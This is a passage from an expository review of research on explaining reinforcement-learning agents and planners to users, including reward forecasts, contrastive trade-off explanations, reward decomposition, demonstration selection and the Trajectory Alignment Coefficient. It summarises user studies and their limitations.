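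In *Space Invaders*, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps. It was confident about the first two but less sure when the later ones would come. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the researchers compared the agent's forecasts for firing now and for doing nothing. The agent expected a reward sooner if it fired, but the two forecasts were the same after that, so waiting would only have delayed the reward. These lists show the amount and timing of rewards but not the events that earn them. A user would have to know the game to recognise that a reward in *Space Invaders* means a destroyed alien.

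Ruggeri and colleagues instead forecast named events, giving the probability that an event such as picking up a passenger will happen at each future step. If the events cover everything that can happen and each has a fixed reward, the probabilities can also be converted back into expected rewards. The method learns these forecasts separately for a finished policy, so they estimate what the policy would bring about, as a simulation would, rather than record what the agent learned to expect.

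The researchers tested the method on a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and deliver them without running out of fuel. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. The taxi earns 10 points for the pickup and 20 for the drop-off, and loses 100 if it runs out. One unit of fuel changes its whole strategy:

| Starting fuel | Refuelling | Pickup | Drop-off |
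|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | Unlikely | Steps 4–5 | Steps 9–10 |
| 9 units | Steps 4–12 | From about step 18 | From about step 23 |

With 10 units of fuel, the taxi will still turn back to refuel if it meets traffic early on. The forecast also shows some risk of running out at step 10. The researchers suggest that designers could respond by increasing the penalty for failure.

In another situation, the taxi chose to go south, with a pickup most likely at step 2 and a drop-off at step 7. It had about a 0.5 probability of running out of fuel at step 6. Going east to refuel first would have taken longer and carried a comparable risk overall. The Q-values correctly ranked south higher under the given rewards, but many passengers would refuse either trip if they knew the odds.

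Such a refusal would make sense only if the odds were right. Ruggeri and colleagues compared their forecasts with exact calculations and found very small errors on average. However, the probability of running out of fuel was off by as much as 0.17 for actions that the taxi would choose and 0.34 for actions that it would not, which are the ones users ask about in questions such as "why not go east?"

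### What people learned from the forecasts

The papers by Yau, Lin, Towers, Ruggeri and their colleagues contain no studies with users. Their examples show what an expert can find in a forecast, and Lin and colleagues say they still want to test whether users can identify an agent's flaws.

Two other studies asked people for their opinions. In one, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the agent in the grid and asked which better helped them understand its behaviour. People tended to prefer explanations of the whole strategy over those of the next action, and more information over less. The researchers caution that the best next action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so an explanation of it may have seemed trivial.

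Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, asked 228 people to rate how useful explanations of eight robot actions were, from 0 to 10. For each action, people saw either a Q-value or a probability of success. For example, the robot had moved right "because it has a Q-value of 0.621" or because this gave it an 89.7% probability of reaching the table. People without expertise in machine learning rated the probabilities higher, and their ratings varied less. They also favoured explanations that compared the action with an alternative. The comparison with Q-values favours the probabilities, since a bare Q-value means nothing to someone who does not know the scale. The researchers acknowledge that participants did not have to use the explanations, so the ratings show only that the probabilities seemed useful.

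Madumal and colleagues tested understanding more directly. Their 120 participants watched agents play StarCraft II, received explanations and then predicted what the agents would do next. Those who read causal chains predicted better than those who read either of two other kinds of explanation, but the effect on trust was not statistically significant. The test did not measure whether participants approved of what the agent was trying to do.

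Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested whether people could find out why an agent had failed. A world model is a network that predicts how the environment will change after an action, and some agents learn one during training. Singh and colleagues added a reverse world model, which predicts the state that came before. If a user says what the agent should have done, the world model predicts the result of that action. The reverse world model then works backwards from that result to a picture of the situation in which the action would have produced it. The user can compare this picture with the real situation and, if possible, change the real one to match.

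The 70 participants watched an agent fail to make coffee, or make it inefficiently, in a simple video game. The recipes were invented, with ingredients such as lava, so common sense helped little. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed something in the agent's surroundings. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw the generated pictures. All participants then tried to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct.

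| Change | Correct with explanations | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an unnecessary object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The differences were significant in every scenario. People with explanations also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about as long as those without.

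This is good evidence that people can use an agent's expectations to diagnose a failure, but the task suited the method unusually well. The researchers deliberately trained each agent in a single unchanging world so that any alteration would confuse it. The generated pictures tended to show that original world, so participants could find the alteration by comparing two images. For an agent trained in many kitchens, the generated picture might differ from the real scene in several harmless ways. The reverse model also includes no check that the policy would choose the desired action in the pictured situation. Singh and colleagues suggest that users could steer an agent by rearranging its surroundings, but they did not test this.

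The increase in trust is harder to interpret, because the agent had performed badly in all four scenarios. One of the survey's statements was "I am wary of the tool", and some participants may have taken "the tool" to mean the error reports. If they meant the agent, they came to trust it more after seeing how easily it failed. The agent was also trying to make coffee in every scenario, as people wanted. An agent that had learned to make tea would have produced equally clear pictures of the kitchen it expected, and participants would have had to work out from those pictures that it was making the wrong drink.

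## Comparing the chosen plan with the alternatives

An agent can have all the same goals as a user and still choose a plan that the user would reject, because plans often achieve one goal at the expense of another. The delivery robot's designers and the lawyer would both agree with "deliver quickly and safely", but that goal doesn't specify how much delay is acceptable for a smoother ride. The robot took 15 extra minutes to avoid some jolts, which would suit someone sending glassware but not the lawyer. The robot gives a smooth ride more weight relative to speed than the lawyer does, where weights are the numbers that determine how much each goal counts when goals conflict.

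Several researchers have compared the agent's choice with others it could have made, so that users can see what it gained and gave up. Showing users the weights would not help much, because a penalty of 2 points for a jolt means little to someone who doesn't know how many jolts each route involves or how many points a minute is worth.

### What a better alternative would cost

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, developed such a method for planning programs. Their example is a robot that has to cross a building quickly, without hitting obstacles and without intruding on people in private areas. Driving at full speed saves time but risks a collision wherever there are obstacles. The planner calculates

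total cost = k₁ × travel time + k₂ × expected collisions + k₃ × intrusiveness

and chooses the plan with the lowest expected total. The three k's are the weights. To explain the plan, the software takes each concern in turn:

1. It sets a target that improves on the chosen plan, such as arriving 5 minutes sooner.
2. It searches for the best plan that meets the target, keeping the robot's own weights for the other two concerns.
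3. It fills in a sentence template with the gains, the losses and the robot's verdict.

The result might read: "I could arrive 5 minutes sooner by this other route, but I would expect 0.4 more collisions. I did not take it because the time saved is not worth the extra collisions." If no other plan does better on some concern, the software reports that the chosen plan is already the best possible for that concern.

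If the target improvement is very small, the search may find a plan almost identical to the chosen one, and users learn little from the comparison. If it is too large, there may be no plan that achieves it, so the software can accept a smaller improvement at a penalty. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the explanation gives a number of locations instead, for example two where the robot would be somewhat intrusive.

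Whether the 5-minute saving is worthwhile depends on the user's prices. Suppose a minute is worth $1 to the user, so the other route saves $5:

| Cost of a collision to the user | Cost of 0.4 collisions | Better plan for the user |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4 | The other route, by $1 |
| $20 | $8 | The robot's route, by $3 |

The two routes are equally good if a collision costs $12.50, which is 5 divided by 0.4. The robot's choice of the slower route shows that it treats a collision as at least 12.5 times as bad as a minute's delay. A user who prices a collision at $10 can therefore tell that the robot's weights are wrong for them without seeing those weights. Winikoff's contrastive answers for BDI agents can include a similar preference, but not the amounts involved.

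The software offers at most one alternative for each concern, so a user could reject all of them and still prefer a plan it did not show to the chosen one. The comparison also covers only the concerns in the planner's formula. Like a forecast of named features, it could leave out something that matters to the user, such as a deadline.

### An experiment with misaligned plans

Sukkerd and colleagues then measured alignment judgements directly, using 106 experienced workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant received a price list, with entries such as $1 for each second of travel, and had to treat it as their own preferences. Participants then saw three building maps, each with a route proposed by the robot, and judged whether that route was the best available at their prices. The route was the best in half of the scenarios, and in the other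 half the robot had planned with randomly drawn weights that did not match the price list.

All participants saw each route's expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. About half also saw explanations with one to three alternative routes. To check that people understood the task, the researchers asked them to work out the total cost of each proposed route and added one easy scenario. They excluded 7 people who gave invalid answers. The remaining 49 people without explanations and 50 with them gave 297 answers in all.

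Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct verdict by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). Misalignment multiplied them by 0.36 (0.19 to 0.70). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so people with explanations were not right 3.8 times as often. The coefficients of the study's statistical model can be converted into probabilities for an average participant and an average question:

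probability correct = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = 0.75 + 1.34 (with explanations) − 1.01 (if the plan is misaligned)

| Robot's plan | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the price list | 68% | 89% |
| Misaligned | 44% | 75% |

Based on a calculation from the model, people without explanations approved 68% of the aligned plans and 56% of the misaligned ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. With explanations, they approved 89% of the aligned plans and 25% of the misaligned ones. Sukkerd and colleagues do not report these percentages themselves.

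People did not notice when their judgements were less reliable. Without explanations, their average confidence was about 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, and it differed by only 0.01 between aligned and misaligned plans (p = 0.89). Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 (0.09 to 0.74). Most of that increase was justified, because accuracy rose too, but people with explanations still approved about one in four misaligned plans.

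This is strong evidence that information about alternatives can help people judge alignment. It is weaker evidence that the robot's stated reasons help, because the explanations also contained facts about the alternative routes, while people without explanations had to find better routes on the map themselves. A table of the alternative routes, without the robot's reasons, might have worked just as well.

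The explanations were also guaranteed to match the planner's estimates, because the planner generated them from the same formula and estimates it used to choose the route. The researchers marked answers by those estimates too. A robot that underestimated collisions in a crowded corridor would have given an equally clear comparison but led people to misjudge its plan. Half of the plans were misaligned, so the results do not show how useful a warning would be where misalignment is rare.

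Assigning preferences to participants gave every question a right answer, but it also removed much of the difficulty. Participants had exact prices, could use a calculator and had passed a test on applying such prices. Few people could put a price on a collision in a corridor. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), which compares template-based explanations of planning conflicts with ones from a language model, makes a similar simplification. Its 131 participants knew the highest score they could reach, and the system notified them when they reached it.

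### Splitting a Q-value by type of reward

A planner can search for alternatives because it has a model of the building. A learning agent may have only its Q-values, each of which combines all rewards into one number. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues propose dividing the reward into meaningful types before training. The agent then learns a separate Q-value for each type and takes the action with the highest sum. In a racing game, for example, the separate values would show whether a car swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle.

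The delivery robot's Q-values of 8.1 for the street and 7 for the yard divide as follows:

| Route | Jolts | Delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Yard | −2 | 9 | 7 |
| Street minus yard | +2 | −0.9 | +1.1 |

The last row shows that the robot chose this plan because it gives up only 0.9 points on delivery and saves 2 points on jolts. When there are many types of reward, the software reports only the smallest set of advantages sufficient to justify the choice, as Lin and colleagues' method does. It also reports the main disadvantages, to show why the agent needed all of those advantages. Here the explanation would be "fewer jolts, despite later delivery".

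Sukkerd and colleagues compare whole plans in minutes or collisions, whereas these comparisons cover one action and are in points. A large value can mean either that the agent gives a lot of weight to that type of reward or that it predicts it will collect a lot of it.

The separate values also have to describe the same future, and with an earlier learning method, called the Hybrid Reward Architecture or HRA, they often do not. The difference lies in how each type's value takes account of the next state:

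- HRA: reward of this type + γ × the highest value that any next action has for this type
- Corrected rule: reward of this type + γ × the value, for this type, of the next action with the highest total

HRA calculates each type's value as if the agent will pursue only that type from then on. Juozapaitis and colleagues show the consequences in a small grid containing cliffs, gold bars and a treasure chest. An HRA agent standing directly below the treasure kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Moving up would have brought the treasure and ended the game. After any other move, the treasure value still included getting the treasure later, and the gold value included a trip to the gold bars. Together, these values were higher for walking into the wall than for moving up.

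The agent chose by adding up these values, so a chart of them would accurately show what drove the choice but give a false forecast. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, under the corrected rule, each value converges to the correct forecast for the best overall policy if the agent stores its values in a table. A neural-network version also came very close to the correct values in the grid.

Divided values can reveal a mismatch between what designers want and what drives the agent. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the designers wanted a safe landing, but they had added smaller rewards for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad to speed up learning. These smaller rewards determined almost all of the agent's decisions, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. Because the agent landed safely, its results alone did not reveal this. *Value Function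 Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the technique to actor-critic methods, another large family of learning algorithms, and also presents it as a tool for designers.

### Can people infer an agent's priorities?

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars, which are bar charts of the divided Q-values, on 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched an agent in a simple strategy game choose which of four objects to attack. One group saw reward bars, another saw maps of which objects influenced the agent most, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

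People who saw reward bars wrote better descriptions than people who did not (p = 0.012). Eight participants noticed a fault in the agent, and all of them had seen the bars. The agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly forces even when it was attacking enemies. It had learned to predict these penalties while still making random moves, some of which hit friendly forces, and it kept predicting such accidents after the random moves had stopped.

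Before each explanation, participants also predicted the agent's next target. On three of the 14 decisions, people who saw both kinds of explanation did worst and people who saw neither did best. Some of those who saw both found the amount of information confusing and often ran out of time. A good general description of an agent's priorities therefore did not guarantee good predictions of particular decisions.

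In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked participants more directly about agents' priorities. They trained agents with different rewards for driving on a motorway. An agent called "Fast and Furious", for instance, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent. Some participants saw images with reward bars, while others saw only video clips. The images or clips showed either typical moments or moments when the agent's choice strongly affected its expected reward.

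Reward bars improved people's answers, both among the 127 participants who judged the motorway agents and among 159 others who judged agents playing Pacman. They worked less well when two priorities were close. These are the success rates for "Fast and Furious":

| What people saw | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of typical moments | 18% | 3% to 33% |
| Clips of decisive moments | 26% | 10% to 42% |
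| Reward bars for typical moments | 44% | 34% to 54% |
| Reward bars for decisive moments | 55% | 41% to 69% |

Even the best group was right only about half the time. In the motorway study, confidence and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. In the Pacman study, people who saw only typical clips were less satisfied than the rest. Those who saw reward bars gave better answers than those who saw clips of decisive moments, but were no more satisfied.

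The Pacman result is also weakened by an advantage for people who saw the reward bars, because the correct answers came partly from the same kind of numbers that the bars display. Septon and colleagues determined the agents' priorities by observing their Q-values and actions over several games. They couldn't infer these priorities from the rewards. An agent gets 1 point for an ordinary pill and up to 160 for a ghost, but there are so many pills that an agent with unaltered rewards concentrates on them.

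### Showing the action that the agent rejected

Reward bars show the reward an agent expects, but not what would happen on the road. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduces COViz, a method that shows the outcomes of both the chosen action and an alternative in a video. COViz makes the agent take its second-best action at a given moment and then follow its normal policy for a few more steps (seven in the studies). In the video, a green car follows the agent's actual choice, while a red rectangle shows where the alternative would have taken the car.

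The two paths are often almost the same, because a driver who changes lanes a moment late usually ends up in the same place. The software therefore selects the moments where the choice matters most, using

importance = |value of the final state on the chosen path − value of the final state on the alternative path|

The researchers ran two studies with three motorway agents. In the first, 115 people each saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people watched the plain clips and then saw all three types listed in the table. They had to work out which of two rewards each agent prioritised.

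| What people saw | Correct, first study | Correct, second study | Satisfaction out of 7, first study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips without explanations | 31% | Not included | 5.4 |
| Alternative outcomes (COViz) | 42% | 40% | 4.9 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% | 5.06 |
| Both | 64% | 63% | 5.29 |

The combination did significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. It helped most with an agent that earned 8 points for being in the right-hand lane and 3 for changing lanes. Since the agent had to change lanes to reach the right-hand one, people could not easily tell from its behaviour alone which of the two it was pursuing. In the second study, people always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but the first study does not have this problem.

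Amitai and colleagues say that COViz and reward bars each beat guessing when used alone. That is true if people chose between three answers, as in the earlier motorway study, but not if they chose between two. Either way, people with only one explanation were wrong more than half the time, yet their average confidence was about 4 out of 5. People who saw no explanation had the lowest accuracy and the highest average satisfaction, though differences in confidence and satisfaction between the groups were not significant. In the second study, 57% ranked the videos first and 53% ranked the combination last, although the combination had helped them most.

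When the researchers repeated the test with typical moments instead of decisive ones, either explanation alone sometimes worked no better than guessing. They suggest making the agent follow a whole sequence of alternative actions, since one different action is too easy to undo. The method currently compares the agent's choice with its second choice, which may not be the option the user wanted, so users could also choose the alternative themselves.

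*RACCER*, by Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), reverses the comparison. The user names an action, and the software searches for a nearby situation in which the agent would take it. It favours situations that the agent can reach in a few likely moves and that reliably lead to the named action. The lawyer might learn that the delivery robot would cross the yard if it first went round to a smoother entrance. That could help the lawyer get a faster delivery, but it does not show how much extra time the robot would take to avoid a jolt.

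None of these motorway studies measured whether people approved of the agents' priorities. A participant who correctly worked out that "Fast and Furious" put speed first did not have to decide whether to ride in its car. Sukkerd and colleagues did measure approval, but told people which preferences to judge by.

### Agents that take their priorities from the user

Some newer agents accept weights for their objectives as an input and adjust their behaviour to match. A user who sets (0.75, 0.25), for example, gives the first objective three times the weight of the second. But users may choose weights without knowing whether the resulting behaviour will fit their goals. *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems* (2023) reports that the people who set such preferences are often unaware of the underlying trade-offs, and that it is unclear how their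 settings affect the plans.

In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) try to identify which parts of an agent's behaviour produce the trade-off at a given setting. They record the agent, cut the recordings into segments of 20 steps and group similar segments. They then train one copy of the agent on all the segments and, for each group, another copy on everything except that group. If leaving out a group raises one objective and lowers the other, that group helped to set the balance between them.

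One of their agents controls a two-legged running robot that has to balance speed against energy use. With the two goals weighted equally, leaving out a group of short, slow hops raised the speed score by 34% and lowered the energy-saving score by 15%. Leaving out a group of long strides lowered the speed score by 29% and raised the energy-saving score by 11%, but leaving out another group of long, fast strides raised the speed score by 24%. A user could infer from the first two results that the agent saves energy by hopping and gains speed by striding, but the third does not fit that account.

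The copies do not always imitate the original agent well. In a swimming task with most of the weight on saving energy, the copy trained on all the segments scored 36% higher for speed than the original agent. The largest change from leaving out any one group was 28%, which could reflect poor copying as much as the agent's own priorities. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and have not tested the explanations on users.

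Users may also not know which weights they want until they see what is available. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in language-model agents that plan trips and shopping. A traveller might ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8, and the agent would then exclude anything lower. But the traveller might happily accept a 3.3 if meals cost less than $30, and would not think to mention it.

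Agents in the study worked with simulated users, each with a hidden formula that determined which plans they would accept. Before revising a user's request, an agent could get up to ten responses by asking questions or showing plans for feedback. A separate planner then searched for a plan that met the revised request. Adding a single correct trade-off to the original travel request raised one planner's share of acceptable plans from 12% to 55%.

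Most agents did not discover such trade-offs, because they asked about preferences instead of showing options. Their revised requests covered at most 32% of the acceptable plans, on a measure that gives more weight to plans users would feel strongly about. The single correct trade-off covered over 52%. On the travel tasks, with the same model and the same limit on feedback, showing plans beat asking questions by 9.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 15.0) on a 100-point scale of how well a revised request matches what the user would accept. With a second model, the advantage was 11.2 points.

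To check the simulation, the researchers asked 20 people to choose between pairs of plans on behalf of a described traveller. Most participants agreed with the simulated user in 11 of 12 scenarios, and they split evenly in the other. Individual choices matched the simulated user's 76% of the time. The participants were again judging by someone else's preferences. The simulated users also had fixed preferences, so the results do not show whether seeing plans helps real people discover what they want or steers them towards whatever the agent chooses to present.

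Zhang and colleagues use the comparison to help the agent learn about the user. Sukkerd and colleagues use it to explain the agent to the user, but one exchange could do both. If the delivery robot had offered the lawyer a choice between arriving at 12:10 without jolts and at 11:55 with some, the lawyer would have learned that the robot was arriving later to avoid jolts, and the robot would have learned about the deadline.

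## Teaching users the system's objective

An explanation of one action may not help a user predict the next. "I took the street because it has fewer jolts" explains only one of the delivery robot's trips. The robot's whole objective is to earn 10 points for a delivery and avoid losing 2 for each jolt, with later points discounted. A user who knows this can predict that the robot will cross the yard if the street route becomes long enough, and that it will ignore tomorrow's deadline as well as today's. Reward bars show how the points add up for one action, but users still have to work out how the same priorities apply in other situations.

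Designers can convey an objective by describing the reward function, or by showing people behaviour from which they can infer it.

### Describing the reward function

Many reward functions, like the cost formula in Sukkerd and colleagues' planner, are weighted sums of quantities called features, such as the number of jolts. An explanation can list every feature with its weight, rank the features by importance, or merge similar ones into groups. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), by Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah, sets out a plan for studying such explanations for robots that learn a person's goals through interaction. Sanneman and Shah expected people to teach these robots better if they could see what the robots had learned incorrectly. The paper reported no results, but several experiments followed.

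Sanneman and Shah compared many kinds of explanation in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). When a reward function had more features, people understood it less well and reported a higher workload. Direct information about the reward helped at every level of complexity, but giving people all or nearly all of it came with a higher workload. Grouped features supported understanding better than the remaining kinds of explanation, and in complex settings they also came with a lower workload and better ratings.

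Understanding a reward function can mean knowing the agent's priorities or knowing what it will do. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) tested four measures of this understanding with people and found that the measures fell into two groups, one for each meaning. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) then used one measure from each group.

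For the measure of priorities, called feature ranking, participants put a list of features in order of importance. Their score is

feature ranking = pairs in the same order in both rankings / all distinct ordered pairs in either ranking

Suppose the correct order is A, B, C and a participant answers A, C, B. Both rankings place A before B and before C, so they share two ordered pairs. They order B and C differently, which adds two more pairs to the total, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

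For the measure of behaviour, called best demonstration, participants draw the route they think is best under the agent's reward function:

best demonstration = 1 − (reward of best route − reward of participant's route) / (reward of best route − reward of worst route)

The delivery robot's best route, along the street, is worth 8.1 points, and the route across the yard is worth 7. If the worst possible route is worth −2, a lawyer who wrongly expects the robot to cross the yard scores 1 − 1.1/10.1, or 0.89. Someone can therefore score highly despite a wrong prediction when two routes have similar values.

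The 2023 study tested grouped explanations on 51 people who collected rewards on a 5 × 5 grid, and on 47 others who collected coloured samples. The explanations were heat maps that merged squares or colours into between one and eight regions. Software chose the regions by maximising

informativeness − β × complexity

Informativeness is how much information about the rewards the regions preserve. Complexity is how much detail they keep about the squares or colours, and β sets how heavily that detail is penalised. The researchers also made some deliberately unhelpful maps, such as vertical strips that ignored the rewards. They scored each map's distortion, which is the average squared error when someone estimates a reward from its region. For example, if crossing cobbles loses 2 points and crossing gravel loses 1, merging them into "rough ground" with a loss of 1.5 points gives a distortion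 of 0.25.

The table shows correlations. Workload comes from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about matters such as effort and frustration.

| Rewards | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, changing gradually | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, changing gradually | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
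| Colours, changing in steps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

When the researchers combined the two kinds of reward within each experiment, more complex maps significantly increased workload in both experiments. More accurate maps consistently helped people rank the features, but helped them choose routes only in the grid experiment. In that experiment, the heat map covered the grid where people drew their route. In the colour experiment, they had to carry the information over to a separate grid, and some found the best route by guessing.

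These experiments measured whether people understood a given reward function, not whether they agreed with it. The researchers also gave participants the features to rank, so the test could not show whether people would notice a missing one, such as the lawyer's deadline.

### Choosing informative demonstrations

People can also learn an objective by watching the agent, but some demonstrations teach much more than others. Suppose the lawyer thinks the robot is equally likely to put smoothness first or speed first. It then takes a long paved street instead of a short cobbled yard. The lawyer gives this choice a probability of 0.9 if the robot puts smoothness first. If it puts speed first, the probability is 0.3, since the yard might be blocked. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "smoothness first" becomes

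(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

A second, independent demonstration of the same kind would raise the probability to 0.9. But if the street were also the shorter route, the robot would be equally likely to take it under both objectives, say with a probability of 0.9. The result would then be 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5, the lawyer's starting value, and the lawyer would learn nothing even from a hundred such trips. For the same reason, nobody could tell which objective the game-playing agent was pursuing while the coin was at the end of the level.

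Well-chosen demonstrations can also reveal how much weight a robot gives to a priority. With a discount factor of 0.9, a delivery by the street is worth 7.29 points if it takes four moves and 6.56 if it takes five. A delivery across the yard is worth 9 points minus the jolt penalty. If the robot takes the street when that route needs four moves but crosses the yard when the street needs five, the penalty must lie between 1.71 and 2.44. Few people would do this arithmetic while watching a robot, so a method that relies on it may choose demonstrations that people can't interpret.

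*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) studied how to teach people a robot's objective, using a simulated self-driving car. The car's objective combined five features, including distance from another car and progress towards its goal. On an empty road, a cautious car and an aggressive one change lanes in the same way. When another car is in the target lane, the cautious car brakes and merges behind it, while the aggressive car speeds up and cuts in. The software chose examples to show from 21,216 traffic situations, each time picking the one that would most increase a modelled viewer's belief in the car's true objective.

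One example was enough for a modelled viewer who reasoned perfectly, because every rival objective would have produced at least a slightly different path. Huang and colleagues also modelled viewers who reason less exactly. In the most successful version, viewers reject an objective only if its best path looks clearly different from the one they saw.

The researchers recruited 191 people online and excluded 30 who failed an attention check. After watching the examples, participants saw six new situations and chose which of four paths the car would take. Their score was their confidence, counted as negative if they chose wrongly. The number of examples had almost no correlation with scores (0.03). The best of the inexact models led to higher scores than the perfect-reasoning model (p = 0.025), but the researchers picked it after seeing how all the models had done, which makes the result look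 stronger than it is. That model did not significantly outperform a typical random set of eight examples (p = 0.23).

Participants had often overgeneralised. Those who saw the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think that it always merged in front. They then did worse on cases where it merged behind than people who had seen no merging. Huang and colleagues therefore added examples until each of the car's strategies appeared at least once. In a further study with 63 participants, this version outperformed random examples (p = 0.049), though the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Random examples that covered every strategy did not outperform the original random examples (p = 0.159). Covering the strategies thus seems to matter, while the evidence for modelling the viewer is weaker.

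A system can select spoken descriptions in a similar way. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), participants imagined meeting a warehouse robot in a corridor and asking what it was doing. When the robot described the most informative steps of its plan first, 85% of predictions were correct after about two actions, or a fifth of the plan.

### Scoring a reward function against a person's preferences

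People who can't assign weights to features can often say which of two results they prefer. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such preferences to check a reward function. A person ranks several examples of behaviour, called trajectories, and software ranks the same examples by their total reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

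coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Doubling every reward leaves it unchanged, as it should, because the agent would still behave the same way.

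Suppose a self-driving car gets 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A risky trip with a 10% chance of crashing averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather the car stayed parked. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs, which gives a rank correlation of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The coefficient can be this high even though the car would risk a crash to avoid staying parked, because it counts every reversed pair equally, however serious. To correct this reversal, the designers would have to set the crash penalty above 90 points.

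The coefficient also measures agreement only on the behaviour that people rank. If the delivery robot arrived before noon in every example, the lawyer's ranking could match the robot's perfectly even though the robot's reward function left out the deadline. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking a varied set of examples for this reason.

They tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning, who repeatedly chose between two reward functions for an agent that had to find food and water. A choice counted as correct if the chosen reward function trained the better agent.

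| What participants saw | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Reward functions, coefficient and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The improvements were statistically significant, but the test favoured the coefficient because the researchers took the "expert" ranking from the same measure of success they used to judge the trained agents. The coefficient therefore already reflected much of what the test measured, whereas a real expert's preferences might be inconsistent or mistaken.

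In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used human judgements. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips of a simulated spacecraft landing, and eleven practitioners then adjusted eight reward weights to match that researcher's preferences. All eleven could see the total reward for each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained with the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of trials if the practitioner had seen the coefficient, compared with 20% otherwise (p = 0.042). Workload was also about 30% lower for practitioners who saw the coefficient. With five or six people in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

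Participants still changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient, compared with 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed a method that learns a reward function directly from the preferences by maximising a smoothed version of the coefficient. In the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, this method produced more distinct driving styles than a standard method. Both user studies involved specialists building agents, so they do not show whether ordinary users could judge a finished system by its coefficient.

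### Correcting the objective after a mismatch

A user who finds a mismatch may not know what caused it. Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, in *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents*, give the example of an agent that recommends a run to a user who objects that it is raining. The agent may not have known about the rain. Or it may have known, but not that the user prefers to avoid running in the rain, or refuses to do it at all. Each cause needs a different correction, which the user and agent find through a dialogue:

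1. The agent gives the goal, the recommended action and the circumstances it considered.
2. The user points out which part is wrong.
3. If that part follows from facts the agent treats as certain, the agent shows the smallest set of facts that implies it, and the user removes the false one.
4. Otherwise, the user says what the agent should have concluded. The agent then looks for the obstacle, which may be a preference, a missing rule, an unmet condition or a conflicting fact, and the user can correct it.

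If the agent ranked running above yoga but the user wanted yoga, the user can change the ranking. If the agent wrongly believed the weather was dry, the user can correct that belief without changing the preference for running. Wolff and colleagues have not tested the dialogue with people, and they warn that letting users change everything could stop the agent working properly or create safety risks.

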